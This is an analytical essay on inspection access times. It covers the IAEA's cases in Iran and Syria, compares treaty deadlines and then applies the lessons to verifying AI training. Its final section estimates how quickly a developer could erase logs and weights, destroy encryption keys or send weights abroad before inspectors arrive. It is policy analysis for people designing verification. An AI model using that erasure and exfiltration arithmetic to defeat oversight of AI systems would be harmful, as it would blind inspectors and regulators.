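Except at Kalaye, the waits were short because the states had done most of the cleaning before the agency asked to visit. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) gives the dates for the other two Iranian sites. Iran began clearing Turquzabad in July 2018, six months before the agency first asked about it, and had finished razing Lavisan-Shian three months before inspectors saw it.

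The agency also reported conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), these included questions that inspectors planned to ask.

### Kalaye Electric

Kalaye Electric was a workshop where Iran made parts for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iran told the IAEA (2003) that it had used no nuclear material there and had tested its designs only by simulation. A parts workshop did not count as a nuclear facility, so the agency had no automatic right to inspect it and instead appealed to Iran's stated policy of transparency.

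Iran let inspectors look around the building in the spring of 2003 but did not let them take samples. The inspectors asked again in July and took samples in August, according to MideastWeb, a weblog that quoted the agency's report. By then Iran had substantially altered the building.

Despite the renovation, the IAEA found particles of both low and highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with less than two kilograms of uranium gas. It had earlier said the missing gas had leaked from its storage cylinders.

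The highly enriched particles were harder to interpret. Investigators had found them concentrated at Kalaye and a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2004 a diplomat reasoned in Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* that contamination would have spread evenly through Iran's nuclear installations if Iran had no undeclared work to hide. The uneven pattern suggested that someone had brought in material or equipment and later removed it.

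Iran said that its foreign supplier had sent it contaminated centrifuge parts. The agency later accepted that imported parts were the source of such particles, and its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) cites its 2008 findings on this. The diplomat had been right that somebody had brought equipment in, but people in another country had enriched the uranium found on it. The laboratories had measured the enrichment correctly but could not tell from it who had done the enriching.

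### Turquzabad

Turquzabad was an open-air warehouse with shipping containers. Trucks had already been removing items for two months when Israel publicly accused Iran in September 2018 of storing nuclear equipment there. Satellite pictures show scraping and landscaping from early November. The Institute for Science and International Security (2019) thought workers had also spread earth and rubble where the containers had stood, to make the site look like a derelict yard.

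Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad on 22 February 2019 and found particles of natural uranium that had probably come from a conversion plant. Further analysis found low enriched particles with traces of uranium-236, and slightly depleted ones. Iran replied that the site was a scrapyard, and that a machine from a declared nuclear facility might have ended up there after the Bandar Abbas uranium plant sold it. To check this, the agency took samples at Bandar Abbas, where the dust contained characteristic impurities that the Turquzabad particles lacked.

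Iran then suggested that saboteurs had planted the uranium. Inspectors had noticed an unusual number of security cameras at the warehouse and asked whether any had filmed the saboteurs. Iran said it had installed the cameras only after the Israeli accusation, but photographs in the Iranian press showed that they were there earlier.

The best evidence against sabotage was that some of the Turquzabad particles matched uranium used at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. Iran had secretly made uranium metal there between 1995 and 2000, almost all of it from one imported batch. That batch contained a distinctive proportion of uranium-236, which the supplier had recorded in the export papers and the agency had confirmed. Those particles had the same proportion, and their uranium-234 matched too. The agency had kept the material from those experiments under seal since 2003, so a saboteur could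 hardly have taken dust from it. A saboteur could in theory have used uranium from the supplier's own stock, but Iran produced no evidence of that.

The agency also linked Turquzabad to Varamin, a small undeclared plant where Iran processed uranium ore and converted it into other compounds from 1999 to 2003. Before demolishing most of Varamin in 2004, staff sorted its equipment by contamination and importance, then packed it into 13 containers. The agency concluded that the containers ended up at Turquzabad and stayed there until 2018.

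But the containers were gone. The agency thinks workers cut some up on the spot and moved others away intact. Iran says it cut them all up for scrap, and in April 2025 it showed the agency a video of how quickly it could be done. Iran also suggested a visit to the smelter. The agency was willing to go, but pointed out that this would not reveal what had been inside the containers or where the contents were now. The agency also has no explanation for particles at Turquzabad with up to 18 per cent uranium-235.

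In its May 2025 assessment, the agency concluded that Varamin and two other sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that ran until the early 2000s (The Jakarta Post, 2025). Iran's Permanent Mission replied in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that nobody had produced evidence of diversion to military purposes. The agency cannot contradict Iran about where the uranium is now, because it does not know whether Iran used it up, mixed it with declared stocks or still has it.

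### Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israel bombed a large building in the desert of eastern Syria. Syria bulldozed the site and built over it. The IAEA received information only in April 2008 that the building had been a nuclear reactor, and inspectors arrived nearly ten months after the bombing, according to the Arms Control Association.

The inspectors had little reason to expect uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) cites information indicating that the reactor was not yet working and that nobody had put nuclear material into it. But the samples contained a significant number of man-made particles of natural uranium, as the agency confirmed in a further report in February 2009.

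Syria said the uranium particles at the bombed site came from Israeli missiles. This was easy to test, because uranium munitions normally contain depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The IAEA (2009) judged the explanation improbable. Inspectors also found natural uranium particles at a small declared research reactor in Damascus. Syria gave two explanations for these, which further sampling did not support, and then offered a third. The IAEA (2010) was still asking to see the debris and any equipment that Syria had salvaged from the bombed building.

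Uranium particles do not show that a building was a reactor, because natural uranium can also come from a laboratory or a store. The agency had to rely on other information, including Syrian purchases consistent with a reactor. In 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and its board found Syria in breach of its obligations.

The case then made little progress for 13 years. In 2024 the government of Bashar al-Assad let inspectors take samples at three places connected with the site, and a year later the agency reported man-made uranium at one of them (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*, 2025). After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government gave inspectors unrestricted access and let them excavate.

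On 29 August 2026 inspectors saw cooling infrastructure that diggers had uncovered, and the agency confirmed that it was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). Syria had also told the agency about another site that summer (Davenport, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, 2026). Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, in the form of fuel rods. In September Rafael Grossi said that the reactor's configuration was "very efficient" at making material for weapons (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

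The Assad government had cleared away the structures above ground, but it had left some of what lay below in place and covered it. The buried cooling system survived for 19 years and was much better evidence of a reactor than the particles were. A state can hide evidence this way only while it can stop inspectors from digging.

### Lavisan-Shian

The one thorough clean-up was at Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Published sources identified the site in May 2003. Iran began demolishing every building there that December and finished by March 2004. The site came up at the agency's board meeting in June, and inspectors were there on the 28th. By 2012 it was a public park, and Arms Control Wonk published photographs of it.

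Albright, Burkhard and Stricker wrote that Iran had cleaned the place so well that no environmental sampling was possible, and that it refused to show inspectors the rubble it had hauled away. In *Explanatory Note*, a reply to the agency, Iran said that inspectors had taken soil and plant samples and found no contamination. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because inspectors could collect soil, but the floors, walls and ducts where dust would have settled had gone with the rubble.

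In 2005 the agency reported that its information was consistent with Iran's explanation that it was returning the land to the city. Iran still cites this in its favour. The clean-up therefore made Iran look more innocent than before, whereas the renovation of Kalaye had only failed to protect it.

Inspectors found uranium enriched to 36 and 54 per cent on vacuum equipment that had once stood at the site. Iran again blamed its supplier, and after Kalaye that explanation was quite plausible.

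The agency returned to the subject in 2019 because it had new information, including photographs, about a disc of natural uranium metal drilled in 2003. It later worked out that the drilling had taken place at Lavisan-Shian. By 2022 it had concluded that Iran had ten such discs, weighing about 10 kilograms in all, and had drilled at least one to make flakes for chemical processing. In 2025 it added that Iran had used the metal for neutron initiators and had tested them with explosives on 15 February and 3 July 2003. The stolen safety report describes a test in the Parchin chamber on the first of those dates.

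None of this came from dust at Lavisan-Shian. The IAEA explained that Iran was providing little information and that the site had changed too much, and too long ago, for further efforts to be worthwhile.

Inspectors learned more by measuring uranium elsewhere. In March 2022 Iran dissolved 302.7 kilograms of metal and solid waste from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in a tank at its conversion plant in Isfahan. The agency knew what proportion of the laboratory's uranium was uranium-236. The proportion in the solution was lower, so the tank must also have held uranium from another source. For example, if the proportion were a tenth lower than expected and the other uranium contained no uranium-236, a tenth of the uranium in the tank would have come from the other source.

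Iran agreed that the tank had held leftovers from earlier work. After subtracting these leftovers, the agency found that the laboratory's waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003. The shortfall was well beyond measurement error, and it meant that Iran had once had more uranium metal than the 10 kilograms the agency knew about. Iran rejects the calculation. The missing uranium could have gone to Lavisan-Shian or elsewhere, and the agency cannot tell which.

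### Why some traces survived

Varamin and Lavisan-Shian belonged to the same programme, and Iran demolished both at about the same time, but uranium dust survived only at Varamin. For several years, Varamin had handled uranium as ore, powder and probably gas. The known work at Lavisan-Shian involved a few kilograms of solid metal, which spreads far less easily. But Iran also razed every building at Lavisan-Shian and only most of those at Varamin, so the difference could be due to the material, the cleaning or both.

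The Kalaye case suggests that the form of the material matters more than the amount. Iran used less than two kilograms there, but it was a gas that reacts with moisture in the air to form a fine dust. Iran also left the building standing. At Parchin, after a much longer renovation, the laboratories found only two particles.

Even when inspectors find plenty of dust, they can use it more easily to contradict a denial than to establish what happened. The two governments had denied everything, and a single man-made particle can be enough to contradict a claim that a place never held nuclear material. To establish what did happen, the agency has to rule out every other way the particle could have got there. It has had to consider contaminated imports, Israeli missiles, a scrapped machine and sabotage, and each new explanation means more letters and often another round of sampling.

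Particles that survive a cleanup can still prove little, as happened at Marivan, an outdoor explosives site in central Iran. In July 2019, right after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad, crews began demolishing the buildings in Marivan's support area. The agency asked Iran to stop, but demolition went on until December. Inspectors gained access in August 2020 and still found particles of depleted uranium. Iran said these might have come from a mine that another country had run there decades earlier. The agency stopped pursuing the particles in 2023, although it noted that depleted uranium can also be used in neutron initiators.

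The agency nevertheless concluded that Iran had tested full-size implosion systems at Marivan in 2003. It matched ground-level photographs of the site to satellite pictures by the shape of the mountains, and it had information about the neutron detectors that Iran had prepared. Inspectors might have learned more from the control bunker, but they could not get into it during their visit, and Iran had demolished it by January 2021.

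James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, used Kalaye and Dair Alzour to argue that access delays of a few weeks do little harm, because a perfect clean-up, if it is possible at all, would take many months (Acton 2015, *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*). Lavisan-Shian, where demolition took about four months, fits his estimate reasonably well. But his examples are places where cleaning failed. If Iran or Syria had cleaned a site perfectly, and nobody had photographed it or informed on it, nobody would know to include it as an example.

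## How quickly treaties let inspectors in

Acton was defending the 24-day limit in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the longest Iran was supposed to take over a disputed request for access. Other agreements have shorter limits, from two hours to about nine days. The limits are hard to compare because one treaty's runs from the request, another's runs from the inspectors' arrival in the country, and the IAEA's rules mainly set how much warning its inspectors must give.

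| Rules | Notice | Deadline for entry | If the state refuses | Site secured meanwhile? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 24 hours; two hours or less on a site already under inspection | End of the notice period, in working hours | At some places the state may offer "other means"; no deadline for settling the dispute | No | Yes, routinely |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | 108 hours after arrival | Inspectors report on the access they got, and member states review it | Yes, by exit monitoring | No |
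| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | State hears of the request within 6 hours; 24 hours' notice of arrival | 72 hours after arrival, about nine days after the request | Loss of treaty rights, collective measures, referral to the United Nations | No | No; not in force |
| 2015 Iran deal, undeclared sites | Request for an explanation first, with no fixed length | 24 days after the access request | Dispute process, then a possible return of UN sanctions | No | No known vote on access |

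### A day's notice under the Additional Protocol

The IAEA adopted its model Additional Protocol in 1997, and states accept it in addition to their standing agreements with the agency. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the text, which requires inspectors to give at least 24 hours' written notice with their reasons. If they are already at a nuclear site for a routine inspection, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. A state could burn documents in two hours, but could not unbolt and remove a heavy machine.

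Inspectors can enter only during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, so notice at noon on a Friday could mean entry on Monday morning. The agency can avoid this delay by choosing when to send the notice. When it finds an inconsistency in a state's declarations, it normally has to let the state explain before requesting access, and the question can reveal where inspectors want to look. The drafters therefore let inspectors skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

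The agency's rights are weaker at places that the state has not declared, which is where a secret workshop would be. Inspectors there start by collecting environmental samples. Laboratory results can take weeks or months, and inspectors gain the right to use radiation detectors and make a proper visual inspection only if those results leave the question open. A state that is "unable" to provide access may offer samples from an adjacent location or some other substitute. The Protocol sets no deadline for settling a dispute over whether the state is really unable to provide access.

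None of this matters much when a state is willing to let inspectors in. David Albright, whose institute published many of the Parchin pictures, gave South Africa as an example in his testimony to the American Senate, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (Albright, 2015). He recalled that South Africa had offered access anywhere and at any time "within reason", which meant only that inspectors should not ask to visit in the middle of the night. But he also pointed out that the Protocol has no immediate penalty for a state that keeps inspectors out.

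### Five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site in another member's territory. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the timetable.

The accusing state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the team travels, which limits leaks. The inspected state learns it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at an airport or other agreed point of entry, and must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. If it objects to the requested boundary, it can propose another that encloses the whole of the first. The two sides then have up to 72 hours at the site to negotiate, and if they don't agree, the inspected state's boundary is used. The state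 must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, the sum of these two limits. With 12 hours' notice, up to five days can pass between the state learning the location and the inspectors entering.

Inspectors get in faster at most sites that a state has already declared under the Convention. The team must reach the boundary within 24 hours, and the briefing can last no more than three hours. With the minimum notice, inspectors should therefore be inside about 39 hours after the state is notified.

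Five days is long enough to remove most equipment, so the Convention has rules for monitoring exits. Within 12 hours after the team arrives in the country, the inspected state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site by land, air or water. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they can keep their own traffic logs, film the exits, and go under escort to any other part of the boundary to check that nothing is leaving there. They can also inspect departing vehicles, within limits, and take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the boundary.

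Under these rules, a state given the minimum notice has 24 hours between learning the location and having to record any traffic. For up to 24 hours more, the only record may be the state's own. Inspectors also have no right to search people or private cars leaving the site, so a scientist can drive home with a box of papers or a hard drive holding every paper in the building.

Inside, the team works under managed access, which means agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. The state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in other ways, such as lifting part of the cover, that what it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. This compromise is sensible for chemical weapons, because a nerve agent can leave residues in a pipe whether or not the computer beside it is on,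 but it would work poorly for an inspection that depended on the computer.

Nobody knows how well the timetable would work, because no state asked for a challenge inspection in more than two decades after the Convention took effect. Starting one is not especially hard, since an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. But the accusing state has to make its suspicions formal and risk finding nothing, perhaps because the other side has used its five days to remove the evidence. The United States has accused other members of violations without requesting a challenge inspection.

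### Nine days under the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would prohibit all nuclear explosions. It can take effect only when every state listed in an annex has ratified it. Several have not, so no one has carried out an inspection under the treaty.

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) gives its Executive Council 96 hours to decide on an inspection request. At least 30 of the 51 members must vote in favour, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless opposition is overwhelming. The team must reach the country within six days of the request, and the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires it to start work in the inspection area within another 72 hours. Inspectors may therefore start as late as nine days after the request, which the suspected state hears about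 within the first six hours.

Nine days is long enough for a state to clear out a workshop, but no state can remove the cavity left by an underground explosion. Inspectors still need to arrive quickly because the radioactive gases that seep up through cracks in the rock decay whether or not the state does anything. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.2 days, so about 30 per cent is left after nine days. If the state stalled for another month, about half a per cent would be left. Xenon-135, with a half-life of nine hours, would be almost entirely gone before the inspectors started work. Argon-37 lasts longer, with a half-life of 35 days, and more than four-fifths of it would remain after nine days.

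These gases can take days or weeks to reach the surface, so inspectors also need time to wait for them and search. The test-ban treaty allows 60 days for an inspection and an extension of up to 70 more, compared with 84 hours for a chemical weapons challenge inspection. The longer limit makes sense because test-ban inspectors may first have to find the site, whereas chemical weapons inspectors want to get into a known place before somebody empties it.

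If a state refuses to correct a breach, the other members can suspend its rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations. The Council can penalise a state that makes a frivolous request for an inspection by charging it for the preparations or suspending its right to request more.

### The Iran deal's 24 days, or 54

The 2015 deal required Iran to apply the Additional Protocol, so the rule of 24 hours' notice for an ordinary visit still applied. The deal added a 24-day limit for settling a refusal, which the Protocol lacks. Critics often compared the two numbers as if one had replaced the other. In practice, though, Iran could dispute a request whenever it wanted more time.

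The procedure applied to undeclared sites. The agency first told Iran why it was suspicious and asked for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could request access, which started the clock. Iran and the agency had 14 days to resolve the concern between them, by a visit or by other means. If they failed, a Joint Commission had seven days to advise what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it:

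14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days.

The Commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Five votes were enough, so the American and European members, voting together, could outvote Iran, Russia and China. According to Albright, the 24 days were a compromise between Iran, which had wanted three months, and the other side, which had wanted at most a few days.

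The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, argued in *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors' Access to Suspicious Sites* that the real figure was 54 days. It reasoned that Iran would face no immediate penalty if it still refused access on day 25, because the complaint would then enter the deal's general dispute process, which could take another 30 days.

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, as the deal was formally called, allowed up to five days beyond the 54 for the Commission to consider an advisory board's opinion. A dissatisfied member could then notify the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. If every step took the maximum time, sanctions would return on day 89. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* reported a similar argument, and a reader wrote in a letter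 to The Washington Times (2015) that Iran could stall for months. Both noted that the initial exchange of questions and explanations had no time limit.

These calculations are roughly right, but the 54 or 89 days are how long Iran could refuse access before anything serious happened. The deadline for access was 24 days after the request, and as Acton pointed out, Iran would be breaking the deal from day 25 if it still refused. The time until serious consequences matters more for a state that only wants time to clear a building. It could refuse until day 50, let the inspectors into an empty room, and hope that the other parties would not wreck the deal over a visit that had now taken place.

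The open-ended first stage was a more serious weakness than either number. By the time the 24 days began, Iran would already know which place had attracted the agency's attention and some of what the agency had heard about it. The Bipartisan Policy Center worried that intelligence services would withhold tips if the agency had to share the basis for its suspicions with Iran.

### What Iran could have hidden in 24 days

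Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary and a physicist who helped negotiate the deal, had said in April 2015 that the United States expected "anytime, anywhere" access. The final deal did not include it, but Moniz and others argued that 24 days was still short enough because nuclear material leaves lasting traces. President Obama said a nuclear programme was "not something you hide in a closet", and Acton took the same view.

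Albright and Olli Heinonen, the former head of IAEA safeguards, disagreed, arguing that Iran could empty and refit a small workshop for weapon parts in 24 days. Albright, who took no position on whether Congress should support the deal, told the Senate that Iran could probably use that time to hide activities such as explosives tests for a bomb, a small factory for centrifuge parts, or a small enrichment plant with at most a few hundred advanced centrifuges. He thought it would struggle to hide a large uranium conversion plant, thousands of centrifuges, a reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium, or explosives tests that used natural uranium in place of bomb material.

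So the two sides mostly agreed. Moniz and Acton were talking about places that handle nuclear material, and Albright accepted that the larger ones would be very hard to clean. Inspectors found uranium at Turquzabad even after months of removal and scraping, which supports this view. It would also be difficult to dismantle a plant with thousands of centrifuges in 24 days without a satellite photographing the trucks.

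Albright and Heinonen were right about work that uses no nuclear material. A factory that machines centrifuge parts leaves much the same metal dust as any other machine shop. If it has 20 machines and a crew can remove two a day, the building is empty after ten days, which leaves two weeks to repaint it and install a furniture workshop. Inspectors could wipe every surface and find no uranium because there had never been any. Testing detonators or writing the software for a bomb design would leave no uranium either.

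This gap mattered because, as the Bipartisan Policy Center argued, weapons research was what Iran was most likely to do in secret. Iran already knew how to enrich uranium, and the deal would let it build a large enrichment industry after 15 years. It had more to learn about turning the uranium into a weapon. Obama also argued that inspectors would count uranium from the mine onwards and notice if any went missing. That would make a secret enrichment plant harder to supply, although Iran could have tried to smuggle in uranium and equipment from abroad. But counting uranium would not expose a weapons laboratory that needed none.

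Acton and Albright disagreed mainly about the small enrichment plant. Acton based his argument on the failure of past clean-ups. Albright replied, in effect, that Iran had never before needed to hurry or planned its sites for a quick clean-up. He said Iran had simply forgotten to replace a ventilation duct at Kalaye Electric. He argued that a new plant could have equipment designed for rapid removal and a containment system to keep uranium off the walls.

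Nobody has publicly tested such a design. Even a very small leak can leave detectable particles, so Acton was probably right about an ordinary plant that Iran had to clear in a hurry. Albright's specially built plant is harder to judge, and inspectors would be unwise to count on finding traces there. Even if they found some, they would know only that someone had handled uranium in the building, and the centrifuges could already be running somewhere else.

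### Exits and penalties

A short deadline protects only evidence that takes longer than the deadline to remove. Exit monitoring can protect more, because inspectors may catch an object on its way out. Suppose a crew needs three days to dismantle a machine and load it onto a truck. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to be at the boundary within two days of the minimum notice, so they can film the truck and ask to look inside. The Iran deal didn't require anyone to watch the exits, so the crew would still have had time to remove the machine if negotiators had only cut the 24 days to five.

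Exit monitoring does little to protect papers, because staff can destroy them without leaving the building, as Iraqi staff did in 1997. Preserving such evidence requires letting inspectors in much sooner or keeping a copy elsewhere.

A deadline also needs a penalty for missing it. A government that is hiding something will refuse inspectors if the penalty for refusing is lighter than the penalty for what they would find. Before the 2015 deal, Iran faced no deadline and kept inspectors out of the building at Parchin for 43 months. Albright thought the deal became possible only because it attached serious consequences to a refusal.

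The penalty was cleverly designed to get around the veto. Any permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto sanctions, but under the deal the Council had to vote to keep them lifted, so a single veto would bring them back. However, the full return of sanctions would probably end the deal, and the Bipartisan Policy Center doubted that anyone would risk a diplomatic crisis over a suspicious shed. Albright suggested smaller steps that could start as soon as a delay passed 24 hours, such as slowing nuclear cooperation and approvals of exports to Iran. This was a better idea than waiting for day 25, because a government is more likely to impose a penalty if it can accept the consequences.

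The other parties did eventually use the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions, but not over a 24-day access dispute. The United States left the deal in 2018, and the old UN resolutions came back in 2025 after talks on restoring the deal failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In September 2026, PressTV's *Iran slams Western UN referral push as 'desperate action'* (2026) reported Iran's view that the mechanism had failed.

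UN Security Council resolution 2231 (2015), which endorsed the deal, was set to end ten years after the deal's Adoption Day. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect* (2015) gives that day as 18 October 2015, so the ten years ran out on 18 October 2025. PressTV's *Russia, China reject Western push to use UNSC against Iran* (2026) describes the resolution as expired, while Western governments hold that the older sanctions resolutions are in force again. Either way, the 24-day procedure is no longer operating. The resolution behind the deal has lapsed if Iran is right, and if the Western governments are right, Iran has lost the sanctions relief it received under the deal. Iran stated in the deal that it would treat such a loss as grounds to stop complying.

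Without the reversed vote, a permanent member of the Security Council can again use its veto to protect a state that refuses access. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council for failing to meet its obligations. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new measures, so the Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act. Iran also has less to fear from a penalty that has already been imposed on it. Its president said that month that it would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

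At the Security Council in October, Rafael Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, which he called its legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

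## How quickly AI logs, weights and data could be erased

The shortest notice in any of these treaties is two hours, which is more than enough time to make an AI model's files unreadable. If the files are encrypted and nobody has kept a spare key, deleting the key can do this in less than a second. Estimates of erasure times have to come from a technical standard and arithmetic, but the evidence of how companies behave when investigators arrive is better, because courts and regulators have dealt with several cases.

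### The evidence of a training run

While a model is training, each chip's working memory holds part of the current weights and the results of unfinished calculations. Inspectors could use this data to see what the chip is doing, but it disappears soon after somebody cuts the power. Scher and Thiergart discuss attaching a secure processor to each chip to save snapshots of its memory, which inspectors could compare with the work the company had declared. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

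Developers also save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals during training, so that a crash destroys hours of work instead of months. The last checkpoint is the finished model, which inspectors could test for dangerous abilities. The earlier ones are more useful for finding out how the company made it. An inspector who had two successive checkpoints, the training data and the code could repeat the training between them and see whether the result matched the later checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart point out that such re-runs need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. If the company has erased the training data, inspectors can still test the model, but they cannot repeat the training.

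The logs may be more useful as evidence. The log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, lists which job ran on which chips and when. Network logs show which machines exchanged data and how much. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas a group of chips answering users' questions can work with a low-bandwidth connection to the outside.

Power records show how much electricity the chips drew, which puts an upper limit on how much computing they did. Baker and colleagues would use such measurements to check whether the computing a company declared added up to the expected total. Power records are less useful for working out what the chips were computing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell training from other work by power use if a state was trying to disguise what it was doing, but easier if inspectors had temporary access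 to the code.

These records would support what researchers call compute accounting, in which the company lists everything its chips did and inspectors check the list. A secret project could have used at most the chip time that inspectors cannot confirm. For example, a data centre that runs 10,000 chips for 100 days uses 24 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm jobs that used 23 million of them, a hidden project there cannot have used more than one million.

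### Overwriting data, destroying keys and destroying disks

The American standard for erasing data is SP 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is meant to help organisations dispose of old disks without leaking secrets, so it describes how to prevent data recovery by the kind of laboratory that inspectors might use. The notice announcing its second revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (NIST, September 2025), defines media sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The July draft of that revision, also titled *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), sets out three levels: clear, purge and destroy.

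The owner of a disk can clear it by using ordinary commands to overwrite every part that a user can reach. Organisations used to do this up to 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against such repeated overwriting because it achieves very little. They say overwriting typically hinders recovery even in an advanced laboratory, but ordinary commands do not reach everything. In their example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical space but shows its user only 900. The drive reserves the other 124 to improve its speed and lifespan, and this space may still hold old data after the user has overwritten everything visible.

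Purging should prevent even an advanced laboratory from recovering the data, while leaving the disk potentially reusable. Some disks have built-in purge commands that also cover the reserve space, although the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly. Cryptographic erasure, the most important form of purging for AI inspections, makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key instead of the data. Many drives now encrypt everything automatically, so their owner only has to erase a short key. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that this typically takes "a fraction of a second", and that its speed matters more as disks get larger.

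Burning a disk, melting it or dissolving it in acid counts as destruction, but shooting a hole through it may leave parts readable. Chandramouli and Hibbard would also avoid shredding for all but the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of a modern disk holds so much data. Connolly writes in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the data-erasure company Blancco, that the final text no longer accepts demagnetising as a way to destroy a disk.

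Ordinary deletion meets none of the three levels. It often removes only a file's index entry, and the contents stay on the disk until other data overwrites them.

The standard distinguishes between verifying an erasure and validating it. To verify it, staff check that the process finished properly by reading the tool's completion report for errors or examining the remains of a destroyed disk. To validate it, they judge whether the target data is gone, and if it isn't, they try a different technique or a stronger method. They should then complete a certificate for each disk with its serial number, the method, the tool, the date and the checker's name.

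Cryptographic erasure is hard to confirm because the scrambled data is still on the disk. The owner has to establish where every key was and that all of them are gone. Confirmation is even harder for an inspector, who cannot tell from the scrambled data whether the company destroyed the key last night or has a copy in a safe in another country.

### From a fraction of a second to 33 hours

The sizes and speeds in this table are assumptions, except the time to destroy a key, which comes from Chandramouli and Hibbard. One terabyte (TB) is 1,000 gigabytes (GB), or a million megabytes (MB).

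| Task | Working | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the key to an encrypted disk | Same for any size of disk | A fraction of a second |
| Overwrite 100 days of power readings, one a minute from each of 10,000 chips | 1.44 billion readings × 8 bytes = 11.5 GB, at 250 MB a second | 46 seconds |
| Send the weights of a model with one trillion parameters over a 100-gigabit link | 2 bytes each = 2 TB, at 12.5 GB a second | 160 seconds |
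| Overwrite those weights on a single hard disk | 2 TB at 250 MB a second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Destroy 1,000 disks in one machine | One disk a minute | Almost 17 hours |
| Overwrite a whole 30 TB hard disk | 30 TB at 250 MB a second | 33 hours |
| Overwrite 1,000 such disks at once | Every disk writes at the same time | 33 hours |

A developer could send the weights to another country in under three minutes, or in 27 minutes over a link a tenth as fast. A checkpoint for resuming training is larger because it also includes the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. If it were seven times larger, sending it over the faster link would take about 19 minutes. A company that has a copy of its model elsewhere can erase the one at the data centre and still have the model, whereas Iraq lost the missiles it blew up in 1991.

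The last two rows are the same because disks can overwrite themselves in parallel. Physical destruction takes longer with more disks, because people have to pull out each one and feed it to a machine. At one disk a minute, a single machine would take 69 days to destroy 100,000 disks, while overwriting them all at once would still take 33 hours.

Those 33 hours are longer than the 24 hours' notice in the IAEA's Additional Protocol, so inspectors who arrived on time would find each disk 72 per cent overwritten. The remaining 8.4 TB could still hold four copies of the weights. After the five days that the Chemical Weapons Convention can allow, the disks would be blank.

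This comparison makes the inspectors' position look better than it is, because it assumes that the company overwrites whole disks regardless of what is on them. Storage systems usually spread a large file over many disks. If the weights were spread evenly over a thousand disks, each would hold 2 GB, which would take eight seconds to overwrite. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing whole disks, because a disk may have moved some of the data to another area without the user's knowledge. Inspectors could not run a model from the fragments left behind, though a large enough fragment might match a copy they had obtained elsewhere.

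The scheduler's log is probably far smaller than the weights, so it would take even less time to erase. As in Iraq, the most informative records are among the quickest to destroy.

### What companies did when investigators arrived

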